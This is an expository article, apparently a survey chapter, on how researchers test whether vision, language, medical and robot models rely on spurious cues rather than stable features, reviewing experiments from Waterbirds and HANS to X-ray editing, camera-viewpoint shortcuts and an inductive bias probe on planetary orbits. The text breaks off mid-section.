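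*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested whether AI judges rely on a shortcut when they read the record of an agent's failed run and say where it went wrong. The researchers moved a cue to another place in the record but left the error where it was. A judge that follows the cue will then name a different step. The researchers also measured accuracy, because a judge may need the cue to find the error even if it doesn't name the step where the cue appears.

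An edit can easily change more than the cue. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder-to-classify object below. Blacking out the top half to remove the digit may make the image look more like one with a 1 to the network, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. This general problem is called missingness bias, in which a model reacts to whatever replaces the removed information rather than to its absence.

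Deleting words has a similar effect. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed all the nouns from language inference examples, and GPT-4o began to favour one answer. It gave its most frequent answer on 65% of MNLI examples, up from 38%. Its accuracy fell by 28.2 percentage points, or by 20.9 after correcting for its bias towards that answer.

After the correction, GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance on MNLI with all nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% and Mistral Large 3 kept 36%. RoBERTa, an older model fine-tuned on the data, kept 72%. On a second dataset, RTE, GPT-4o kept 48% and RoBERTa only 19%, so the results don't consistently suggest that newer models rely less on leftover cues. High figures are also ambiguous, because a model may have memorised the examples or inferred the answer from the remaining words.

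### Changing the strength of the correlation

If a correlation in the data causes a model to rely on a cue, retraining with a stronger correlation should increase the reliance. Medical researchers call this a dose-response relationship. The Waterbirds dataset suits this test because its images are photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, so researchers can choose how often the background matches the bird.

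Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same kind of network on three versions of a bird image dataset, which differed in how often the background matched the bird. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when the background matched half the time, and so carried no information about the bird. It fell to 73.8% when the background matched 95% of the time and to 38.4% when it always matched. They then tested all three networks on birds against a plain grey background, and worst-group accuracy was between 93.7% and 94.7%. The networks could recognise the birds about equally well, so the earlier differences in accuracy came from how much they relied on the background.

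Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, ran a similar test on two newer language models with about a billion parameters each. Singh trained them to classify short texts as positive or negative, using some examples in which negative texts were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. As the share of these examples rose from zero to 99%, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on unaltered texts fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and that of Gemma 3 1B fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. The exact figures depend on the setup, as Llama scored 69.6% in another set of runs at 99%.

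Singh also varied how often word overlap predicted entailment in MNLI. Even when overlap predicted it in 99% of training examples, Llama scored 81.1% on a test where overlap did not help predict the label. It scored 95.8% on examples that fit the cue, which implies roughly 66% on those that contradict it. That is far better than BERT's results on HANS, although these examples are more varied and most don't have complete overlap.

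Researchers can also weaken a correlation in the training data. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples in the style of HANS to the MNLI training data, about 8% of its size, and BERT then scored 100% on all parts of HANS. To check whether BERT had just memorised the sentence patterns, they left some patterns out of the added data. Accuracy still rose from 18% to 84% on one omitted pattern, which involved relative clauses, but fell from 100% to 0% on another. In that second case, BERT rejected "The tourists supported the authors" as a conclusion from "The authors were supported by the tourists". The added data had contained many passive premises with false conclusions and none with true ones, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut.

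A dose-response test gives good evidence that the training data cause a model's reliance on a shortcut, but the evidence comes from retrained copies of the model. Pretraining a large foundation model several times would be very expensive, so these experiments vary the fine-tuning data and provide less evidence about cues the model picked up in pretraining.

### Looking inside the network

The tests so far treat the model as a closed box. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They often train a probe, a small model that tries to read some quantity from these activations. (The "inductive bias probe" used on models of planetary orbits is a different kind of test, based on what a model learns from new tasks.)

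A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the rest of the network may not use it. In another of Singh's experiments, positive texts began with "Speaker 1" and negative ones with "Speaker 2". A probe could easily read this cue from the activations. But when 99% of the training examples contained the cue, Gemma still scored 84.2% on texts without it, compared with 60.2% in the capital-letter experiment.

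To find out whether a network uses information that a probe can read, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Suppose a network adds two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, and answers "waterbird" if the total is positive. A waterbird's body contributes +2 and a landbird's −2, while a water background contributes +3 and a land background −3. A waterbird on land then scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the network misclassifies it. Setting the background number to zero raises the total to 2 and corrects the answer, so the network must have been using the background. If the network had left that number out of the total, a probe could still have read it, but setting it to zero would not have changed the answer.

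Real networks spread information over many activations, so an intervention may miss some copies of the cue or damage something else. But the example resembles what Kirichenko and colleagues found for Waterbirds, where a network's score for an image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird and the background.

They used this structure in a method called last-layer retraining, which has three steps:

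1. Train the whole network in the usual way on the unbalanced data.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns the network's features into an answer, and freeze all the others.
3. Train a new last layer on a small dataset in which every combination of answer and cue is equally common.

The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after retraining.

| Task (cue) | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
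|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Hair colour (gender) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MNLI (negation words) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comments (mention of a group) | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

In Waterbirds, only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against a mismatched background. Retraining only the last layer couldn't teach the frozen layers anything new about birds, so they must already have represented the bird itself, and the old last layer had given that information too little weight. Average accuracy fell because the background helps predict the label on data like the training set.

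This suggests that simplicity bias doesn't always stop a network from learning the harder feature. The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which may have supplied the bird features. But Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar without pretraining, in the images with a digit above a harder object. When the digit always predicted the answer and the lower half showed clothes, the network scored 0% on the worst group, yet a new last layer could still classify the clothes well. When the lower half showed cars and trucks, a new last layer couldn't reach high accuracy. A network may therefore fail because it gives the stable feature too little weight or because it never learned to represent that feature properly, and a new last layer can only fix the first problem.

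Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on more realistic medical data and found that it could raise worst-group accuracy but left the model susceptible to the spurious cue.

### Finding cues that nobody has named

All these tests require someone to suspect a cue first. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2026) introduces BEE, a method that finds candidate cues automatically. It uses a model such as CLIP, which places pictures and phrases in a shared space, so that a photograph of a fire truck lies close to the words "fire truck".

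BEE adds a classification layer in which the weights for each class start at the position of the class's name. Training on labelled pictures then moves these weights. If the weights for "fire truck" move towards "firemen", the classifier may be using firemen as a cue. To get a list of candidates, the researchers extract phrases from automatic captions of the training pictures, and a language model removes those that name a class. For a class *k* with weights $w_k$ and a phrase at position *c*, the score is

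$$s = w_k \cdot c \;-\; \min_{k'} \, w_{k'} \cdot c$$

A phrase scores highly if it lies close to this class but far from at least one other.

Păduraru and colleagues used an image generator to test some of the suspected shortcuts from ImageNet. An ImageNet classifier recognised all 1,000 generated pictures of a peafowl. When the pictures also showed firemen, but no fire truck, it recognised only 5.3% and labelled 93.4% "fire truck". The wrong answers would have been more varied if the firemen had merely made the pictures confusing. Other ImageNet classifiers also did worse on the pictures with firemen, with accuracies from 4.6% to 81.5% in a selection of ten, which suggests that the cue comes from the dataset.

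The evidence is less clear in another case, where adding shrimp and pasta to pictures of a Bernese mountain dog reduced recognition from 99.8% to 10.6%. The classifier chose the expected wrong answer, "American lobster", for only 37.2% of the pictures, so more than half of the drop must have another explanation, perhaps the pasta or the dog appearing smaller.

BEE can work even when the data contain no counterexamples. The researchers removed every bird shown against a mismatched background from the Waterbirds training set and penalised the classifier for leaning towards the phrases BEE had found. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when they used random phrases. On the hair-colour task, it rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%. BEE also depends on the captions mentioning the cue and on the language model correctly judging which phrases are irrelevant.

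In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) looked for cues in single images. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, 196 in this case, and treats each as a token. It can process an image with a patch missing, so the researchers didn't have to fill the gap, which reduces missingness bias. They removed one patch at a time and measured how far the model's confidence in the correct answer fell. They then divided the largest fall from removing a patch outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall from removing one inside it. If these falls are 0.30 and 0.10, the ratio is 3, and the most influential patch is outside the box.

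Kang and colleagues compared three models with the same architecture on 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three classified correctly. The average ratio was 0.64 for a model trained on labels, 0.68 for one trained to fill in hidden patches, and 0.35 for DINO, which learns without labels by matching the outputs of a second network. The training method can therefore affect where a model gets its information, even when its answers are right. The analysis also identified photographs in which the models had relied on a watermark.

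A high ratio doesn't always mean a shortcut. "Space bar" had one of the highest averages, but the rest of the keyboard, which lies outside the box around the space bar, is reasonable evidence of what the object is. The method could also miss a cue that covers many patches, such as grass that fills half the picture, because removing one patch may hardly affect the model's confidence. Kang and colleagues haven't checked their scores against a set of known shortcuts, so the scores are better for choosing images to investigate than for proving that a model relies on a shortcut.

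| Test | What a positive result supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer from the cue alone | The data offer a shortcut | The model may not take it |
| Make the cue and the stable feature disagree | The model's answers follow the cue | The examples may be unusual in other ways |
| Edit only the cue | The cue affects this model's answers | The edit may change something else |
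| Retrain with a stronger or weaker correlation | The correlation causes the reliance | The result comes from retrained copies |
| Read the cue or stable feature with a probe | The information is present | The network may ignore it |
| Change the activations | The network uses the information | The change may disturb other information |
| Retrain the last layer | The network represented the stable feature but gave it too little weight | The feature may come from earlier pretraining |

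## Which shortcuts have been found in large pretrained models?

Researchers have run tests like these on language models, image models, medical models and robot controllers, some far larger than BERT. They found models that react to sentence patterns, traces of JPEG compression, unrelated diseases on an X-ray and the position of a camera. It is harder to show that a correlation in the training data causes these reactions, and the evidence varies considerably from case to case.

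### Sentence patterns in language models

Questions about the same subject often have the same grammatical shape. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied whether language models learn to link such shapes to subjects. They describe a sentence by the order of its parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?", for example, consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb, and the right answer is "France". They compared five versions of each prompt:

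| Version | Example | Same pattern | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

A model that understands the question should answer "France" to the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions. Shaib and colleagues report a model that answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question that gives no good reason for that answer.

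To control the training data, they took pairs of names, such as a place and its country, from a knowledge base derived from Wikipedia and gave each type of relation its own sentence pattern. For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an openly documented family of language models, on 21,606 of these sentences. They then tested each pair in its own pattern and in a different relation's pattern, such as a place and its country in the pattern for a work and its genre. The table shows the share of correct answers in the pair's own pattern, then in the other pattern.

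| Version | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

Some wrong answers fit the relation that the pattern expressed in training. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model answered "province" instead of "Spain" when Catalonia appeared in the pattern that had been used to say what kind of thing something is.

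The models had clearly learned the link, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the pattern overrode the meaning. Shaib and colleagues kept the sentences vague so that no word would give away the relation, so both "Spain" and "province" are reasonable answers to what Catalonia is associated with. In training, only the pattern showed which answer was wanted. Some antonym sentences also keep more of the meaning than intended. One says that a place is perceived "to lack a superficial detachment" with its country, but "lack" and "detachment" nearly cancel out.

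The disfluent sentences kept the order of the parts of speech, but accuracy on them was at most 0.24, even in the pair's own pattern. The pattern was therefore not enough to produce the right answer unless the sentence was also reasonably fluent. This means the Paris example with nonsense words isn't typical of the results of this experiment.

Shaib and colleagues worked out which scores each kind of behaviour should produce in models whose training they didn't control. A model that has memorised that Paris goes with France should answer "France" whatever words surround "Paris", while a model that relies on the pattern should get the answer wrong when the pattern belongs to another subject.

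| Behaviour | Scores with the subject's own patterns | Scores with other patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the task | High, except on antonym and disfluent prompts | The same |
| Has memorised the facts | High on every version | High on every version |
| Has memorised the prompts | High on the exact version only | Not needed to identify this case |
| Relies on particular words | High on exact and synonym prompts only | Low on every version |
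| Relies on the sentence pattern | High on antonym and disfluent prompts too | Much lower |

They applied this scheme to tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions for fine-tuning. GPT-4o gave mixed results when labelling the sentiment of tweets. Its accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.36 on synonym prompts and from 0.50 to 0.14 on antonym prompts, but stayed at 0.50 on disfluent ones. On a language inference task, Llama-4-Maverick scored nearly the same with both kinds of pattern (0.84 and 0.81 for synonyms, 0.60 and 0.56 for disfluent prompts), which Shaib and colleagues interpret as memorisation. But on the tweets, its accuracy stayed at 0.33 on synonym prompts, fell from 0.67 to 0.22 on antonym prompts and rose from 0.50 to 0.67 on paraphrases, which fits none of the profiles.

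Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they can't confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. OLMo-2 7B was trained on it, and its accuracy on synonym prompts for the tweets fell from 0.85 to 0.48.

The way they sorted the prompts is also a problem. They didn't know which patterns a model had seen with which examples, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered the exact version correctly and as unfamiliar if it didn't. An inconsistent model would also do worse on the "unfamiliar" prompts, since it had already failed on nearly identical ones. The memorisation profile is ambiguous too, because these prompts still included the text and the possible labels, and a capable model could have worked out the task from a garbled instruction.

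The link between patterns and subjects can also affect safety, because it can make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request.

### Camera and compression traces in image models

A vision encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that other systems can use, for example to classify the image or answer questions about it. Earlier work had shown that these numbers contain information about how a photograph was taken and processed. Compression, resizing and the choice of camera leave traces in the pixels that are usually too slight for people to see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) investigated why encoders pick up these traces.

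The proposed explanation is that people photograph different things in different ways. In LAION, a large collection of captioned images from the web, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and photographs of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time. An encoder that learns to match images with labels or captions can therefore use the traces these settings leave in an image as a cue to what it shows.

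Stojnić and colleagues measured the link between JPEG settings and labels with Cramér's V, which is 0 for two unrelated properties and 1 when they correspond perfectly. It was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Encoders trained on ImageNet-21k were also more sensitive to the traces, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the cause.

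They therefore created the link themselves:

1. They defined 22 JPEG settings by combining 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour.
2. They randomly assigned one setting to each ImageNet class.
3. They recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise.
4. They trained a separate ResNet-50 for each of several values of *p* between 0 and 100%.

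One experiment measured how much image compression affected an encoder by classifying each test image according to the most similar labelled examples. In one condition, the examples from the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and all the other examples had a different compression. The other condition reversed this. An encoder unaffected by compression would be equally accurate in both, so any gap in accuracy shows that compression affected the classification.

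The gap grew as *p* increased. Strong links reduced accuracy on ordinary test images but increased it on test images that followed the same link. The results were similar for two vision transformers and for a version that used resizing instead of compression. The encoders also revealed more about the camera's make and aperture, although nobody had strengthened those links. Training on one trace apparently made them more sensitive to low-level details in general.

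The researchers assigned the cue at random in this dose-response test, so the result is strong evidence that such a link can cause the sensitivity. It doesn't establish how much of the sensitivity of ordinary encoders has this cause. When *p* was zero, each class contained images with all 22 settings, which also trained the network to ignore compression. Raising *p* both strengthened the cue and removed that training.

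Stojnić and colleagues also trained networks on images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, all compressed with the same settings so that compression carried no information about the class. A simple classifier could still read a test image's JPEG setting from the encoder 29.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing, and the gap in accuracy was 2.0 percentage points. They suggest that the generator had copied traces from its own training photographs. But perhaps networks are sensitive to compression unless training removes that sensitivity, in which case some of it isn't a learned shortcut.

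They also tested links with camera settings, using three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs from LAION. The strength of the link, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.396 in the first set, 0.255 in the second and 0.166 in the third. The type of camera interfered most with encoders trained on the set with the strongest link, and tended to interfere least with those trained on the set with the weakest. Unlike in the compression experiment, the sets contained different photographs, so something besides the link may have contributed.

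The effect is small for a network trained on the original ImageNet images, and two remedies reduced it further. One randomly changed the colours of training images, turned some grey and blurred some. The other added a layer to the trained encoder and trained that layer to make the JPEG setting harder for a classifier to predict.

| Remedy | Accuracy (%) | Gap from compression | Gap from resizing | Gap from camera type |
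|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Altered training images | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Extra layer | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The extra layer also made released models such as CLIP less sensitive. Altering the training images raised accuracy on a test set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, but training on grey and blurred images might help with sketches anyway. The traces are useful evidence for a program that has to tell generated images from photographs, and encoders trained with a strong compression link were somewhat better at that task.

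### Hospital markers and unrelated diseases on X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test whether networks that detect pneumonia also work at other hospitals. As in the earlier example of the two clinics, a network can improve its predictions by using details that identify the hospital, such as the marker for the patient's left side.

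*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) lists other established cues, including the patient's age and sex and devices such as pacemakers and tubes. Cooke, Jung and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to another cue, the presence of a disease other than the one being predicted. Many X-ray models learn to recognise a dozen or more conditions at once, from labels that software extracts from radiologists' reports. Very sick patients often have several of these conditions, so signs of one help predict the others.

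RoentMod is an image editor that adds a disease to a real X-ray in response to a written request. Two radiology readers checked 800 edited images and found 93% realistic. For the six conditions that Cooke and colleagues later used, the requested condition was visible in 89% to 99% of the images.

Cooke and colleagues took X-rays with no reported disease and made six edited copies of each, each with one condition added. They gave the originals and the copies to four models, two of which were foundation models for chest X-rays. Because the models' probabilities weren't directly comparable, they converted each probability to a percentile, its rank among that model's predictions for the whole dataset.

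When the editor added a lung mass, both foundation models' predictions for other conditions rose. Ark+'s predictions for the other conditions rose by 20 to 58 percentile points. ELIXR-B's rose more, by 58 to 75 points for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs.

Some of these rises may be correct, because the editor often added more than Cooke and colleagues requested. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images meant to show only fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other conditions. A rise in predictions of hernia after a request for fluid is better evidence of a shortcut, because the editor rarely added unrelated conditions such as hernia. But Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still have reacted to changes the readers couldn't see. Editing an X-ray without adding a disease would show how much the editing itself affects the predictions.

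They also trained a new model on 65,315 real X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than one without it. On two datasets, its AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a model trained only on real images. One of these datasets had supplied the real training images, and the other had supplied the images used to train the underlying generator. On outside data, its AUC was 1% to 11% higher for five of the six conditions.

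The new model largely stopped raising its predictions for unrelated diseases, but it tended to miss one disease when another was present. The edits had added only one disease at a time, so the model had probably learned that diseases exclude each other. BERT similarly learned a new shortcut when McCoy and colleagues added examples to its training data. The improvement on outside data is encouraging, but it can't all be credited to breaking the link, because the synthetic images also roughly tripled the size of the training set.

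### Medical questions answered without the picture

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six general-purpose models on image-based multiple-choice questions from two medical journals. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*.

Many of these questions describe the patient in detail, so a good doctor could also answer some of them without the image. Gu and colleagues therefore chose 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy in per cent.

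| Options | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7 | 66.3 |
| In a different order | 32.0 | 70.9 |
| All four wrong options replaced | 20.0 | 90.9 |

Without the image, GPT-5 scored well above chance, while GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually declined to answer. GPT-5's score without the image fell when the answer options were reordered, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that it relied on their position. But the drop was only ten questions, and when the image was included, GPT-5 got eight more questions right after the reordering, a gain they attribute partly to chance.

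The bottom row is more informative. When the wrong options were replaced with ones from other questions, GPT-5 without the image did no better than guessing, so it must have been getting information from the original options. It may have seen the questions and answers online during training, or learned which diagnoses tend to appear together as options. Neither would help once the options were replaced, so this test doesn't show whether GPT-5 used a shortcut or had memorised the answers.

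In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on the public training questions from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. They left out the images. The model came out a year before ReXVQA, which rules out most of the memorisation. On a held-out test, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions must therefore contain strong cues to their answers. Like the classifiers given only the hypothesis, this model shows that a shortcut is available. Its high rank is less surprising, since it had trained on several hundred thousand questions in the same format.

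Asadi and colleagues also tested four multimodal models from 2025 on six general and medical benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess, so the result of such a test depends on the prompt's wording. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it assumes an image is there, but they describe this as an inference. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy, so leaked test questions may also have contributed to the scores.

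These results don't show that the models ignore an image when they have one. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. With the images, the models still scored 67–73% on the remaining questions of MMMU-Pro, a test of university subjects, so they must have been using the images there. On a microscopy benchmark, their scores fell from 62–69% to 15–23%, about what guessing would achieve. Part of that drop comes from the method, which removes easy questions and those the models guessed correctly, along with the ones that contain cues.

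Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that supported a different answer option. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% on the original questions to 51.7% on the altered ones. If it had ignored the images, it would have kept its old answers and got almost everything wrong, so the new images changed many of its answers. The remaining errors could come from a habit of giving the original answer or from new images that were harder to interpret. Counting how often GPT-5 repeated its original answer would help distinguish these explanations.

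Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. This is a practical problem whatever the cause, because such a model may diagnose a disease even when a patient's scan has failed to upload.

### Robots that follow the camera

A generalist robot policy is a model that controls a robot's movements using camera images and a written instruction. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator test in which three of these policies were told to put a spoon on a towel. All three tried to pick up a Coke can instead.

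The policies were trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes. Many laboratories contributed datasets, each with its own rooms, cameras and robots, and most of these datasets contain fewer than ten tasks. Of the 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one dataset. For example, one dataset includes picking up the Coke can, and another includes putting the spoon on the towel. A policy can therefore identify the dataset from the scene and narrow down the task without using the instruction.

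Xing and colleagues expressed this with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the camera viewpoint reveals nothing about the task and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no viewpoints and no tasks, it equals

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where *C* measures the variety within the datasets. It is the sum of four entropies in bits, one for the viewpoints and one for the tasks in each dataset. The formula assumes that viewpoint and task are unrelated within each dataset. With one viewpoint and one task per dataset, *C* is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, every entropy is 2 bits, so *C* is 8 and the measure falls to 0.33. The viewpoint still reveals the dataset, but that leaves four possible tasks, and the policy has to read the instruction to choose between them.

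Researchers tested for shortcut learning in a simulator where a robot arm had to move a bowl to a plate. One set of demonstrations paired certain bowl positions with one range of viewpoints, and a second set paired other positions with another range. The researchers then swapped the viewpoints and tested three policies, including π0, which had already trained on large robot datasets. Widening the range of viewpoints within each set, or reducing the distance between the two ranges, made all three policies rely less on the viewpoint and raised success on the swapped tests from zero.

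More variety in the training data can also make a model perform worse. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, one policy's success rate fell to zero. Each viewpoint now identified a single task, which made viewpoint a stronger cue.

The researchers repeated the test with a real robot arm and two cameras. In the basic setup, the left camera recorded 20 demonstrations of the instruction to put a tissue bag on a plate, and the right camera recorded 20 of the instruction to do the same with a snack bag. Both bags were on the table each time, so only the instruction and the viewpoint showed which one to move. After fine-tuning on data like these, π0 often moved the wrong object when the researchers swapped the cameras.

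People watched videos of the trials and gave 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an unclear case and 0 for an attempt to follow the instruction. Xing and colleagues compared two changes to the data:

| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original two sets | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Plus a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

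The third object appeared in both cameras' demonstrations. If it made up half of each camera's data, each viewpoint would go with two instructions instead of one, and the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and instruction would fall from 1 to 0.4. The new demonstrations did not show either original object from the camera that had not recorded it before, so the policy had to apply what it had learned about the third object to the first two.

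The extra demonstrations could have improved the robot's general skill, but they are less likely to explain why the shortcut score fell to zero. The artificial views also helped, even though they involved no new recordings of the robot. The main weakness is that the experiment was small, with about ten trials per condition.

In a related experiment, a banana always appeared with one camera and a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon with the other camera and no tablecloth. Xing and colleagues used software to swap the fruits between images, which lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25. In a simulator, a simplified version of this method lowered the score only from 1.0 to 0.68.

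### How well the cases isolate the cause

The compression and robot experiments isolate the cause best, because the researchers chose which cue went with which answer and trained models on several versions of the data. They could also change the cue at test time without changing the object or the task. The sentence-pattern experiment controlled the training data too, but only tried a perfect link between cue and answer, and its vague sentences had no clear right answer. In the X-ray experiment, the editor often changed more than the cue. The medical question tests didn't alter the training data, so they can't show that a particular correlation caused the models' behaviour.

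| Case | Most important gap | Experiment that would help to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence patterns | The pattern was the only sign of which relation was meant | Name the relation in each sentence, and compare with a model trained on shuffled patterns |
| Compression traces | Weaker links also gave more practice in ignoring compression | Train on real photographs that all have the same compression |
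| Other diseases on X-rays | The editor adds conditions that nobody requested | Edit X-rays without adding a disease, and score only images that readers have checked |
| Medical questions | Cues and memorised questions have similar effects | Write new questions with the same cues, and pair them with images that contradict the cues |
| Camera viewpoint | Small datasets and few trials | Add bridging demonstrations to a large pretraining collection and retrain |

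The table doesn't show how hard it is to trace shortcuts in the largest models to their pretraining data. Shaib and colleagues and Xing and colleagues created their links during fine-tuning, and Stojnić and colleagues trained fairly small networks from scratch. A link in the pretraining data is a plausible explanation for the Coke can result, but Xing and colleagues say they haven't identified which correlations policies trained on the full collection use. A direct test would require pretraining such a policy again on data without the suspected link.

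## Do models that predict well learn the rules behind the data?

A world model is an internal representation of the states and rules that generate the data. Researchers can test whether a model that predicts well has one by using a small simulated world, where they know every rule and can easily retrain the model. The most instructive dispute is about planetary orbits. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, and he could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also explains tides and falling objects.

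In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained on orbits would learn Newton's laws. They used those laws to simulate 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, leaving out the slight pull of the planets on one another. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of tokens, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stood still.

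### Testing what a model learns next

Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law would both give accurate predictions here, so accuracy can't distinguish between them. Vafa and colleagues instead looked at how the transformer generalised from a few examples of a new task. The transformer's inductive bias determines what it predicts for cases the examples don't cover. If pretraining had organised it around Newton's quantities, these predictions should depend on those quantities.

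Their inductive bias probe has five steps:

1. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input.
2. Create many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state, in a randomly chosen way.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on each dataset.
4. Have every copy label the same new inputs.
5. Check whether the copies give the same label to inputs in the same state, and tend to give different labels to inputs in different states.

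The simplest example is their "lattice", a row of up to five positions. A walker starts at position 1, and each token moves it right, moves it left or leaves it in place. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. Each dataset randomly labels every position 0 or 1, so one might label positions 2 and 5 with a 1 and the others with a 0. A model that generalises by position will give the two sequences the same label in every dataset.

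For a finite number of states and two possible labels, the probe produces two scores:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the state of input *x*, and $m_D(x)$ is the label that the copy fine-tuned on dataset *D* gives to *x*. R-IB measures whether inputs in the same state get the same label, and D-IB measures whether inputs in different states get different labels. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a model that gave every input the same label would have a perfect R-IB without distinguishing any states.

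The state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which are all continuous quantities. For orbits, the researchers therefore compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that was given the true state. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer on different functions of the state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

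### Five laws of gravity

They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

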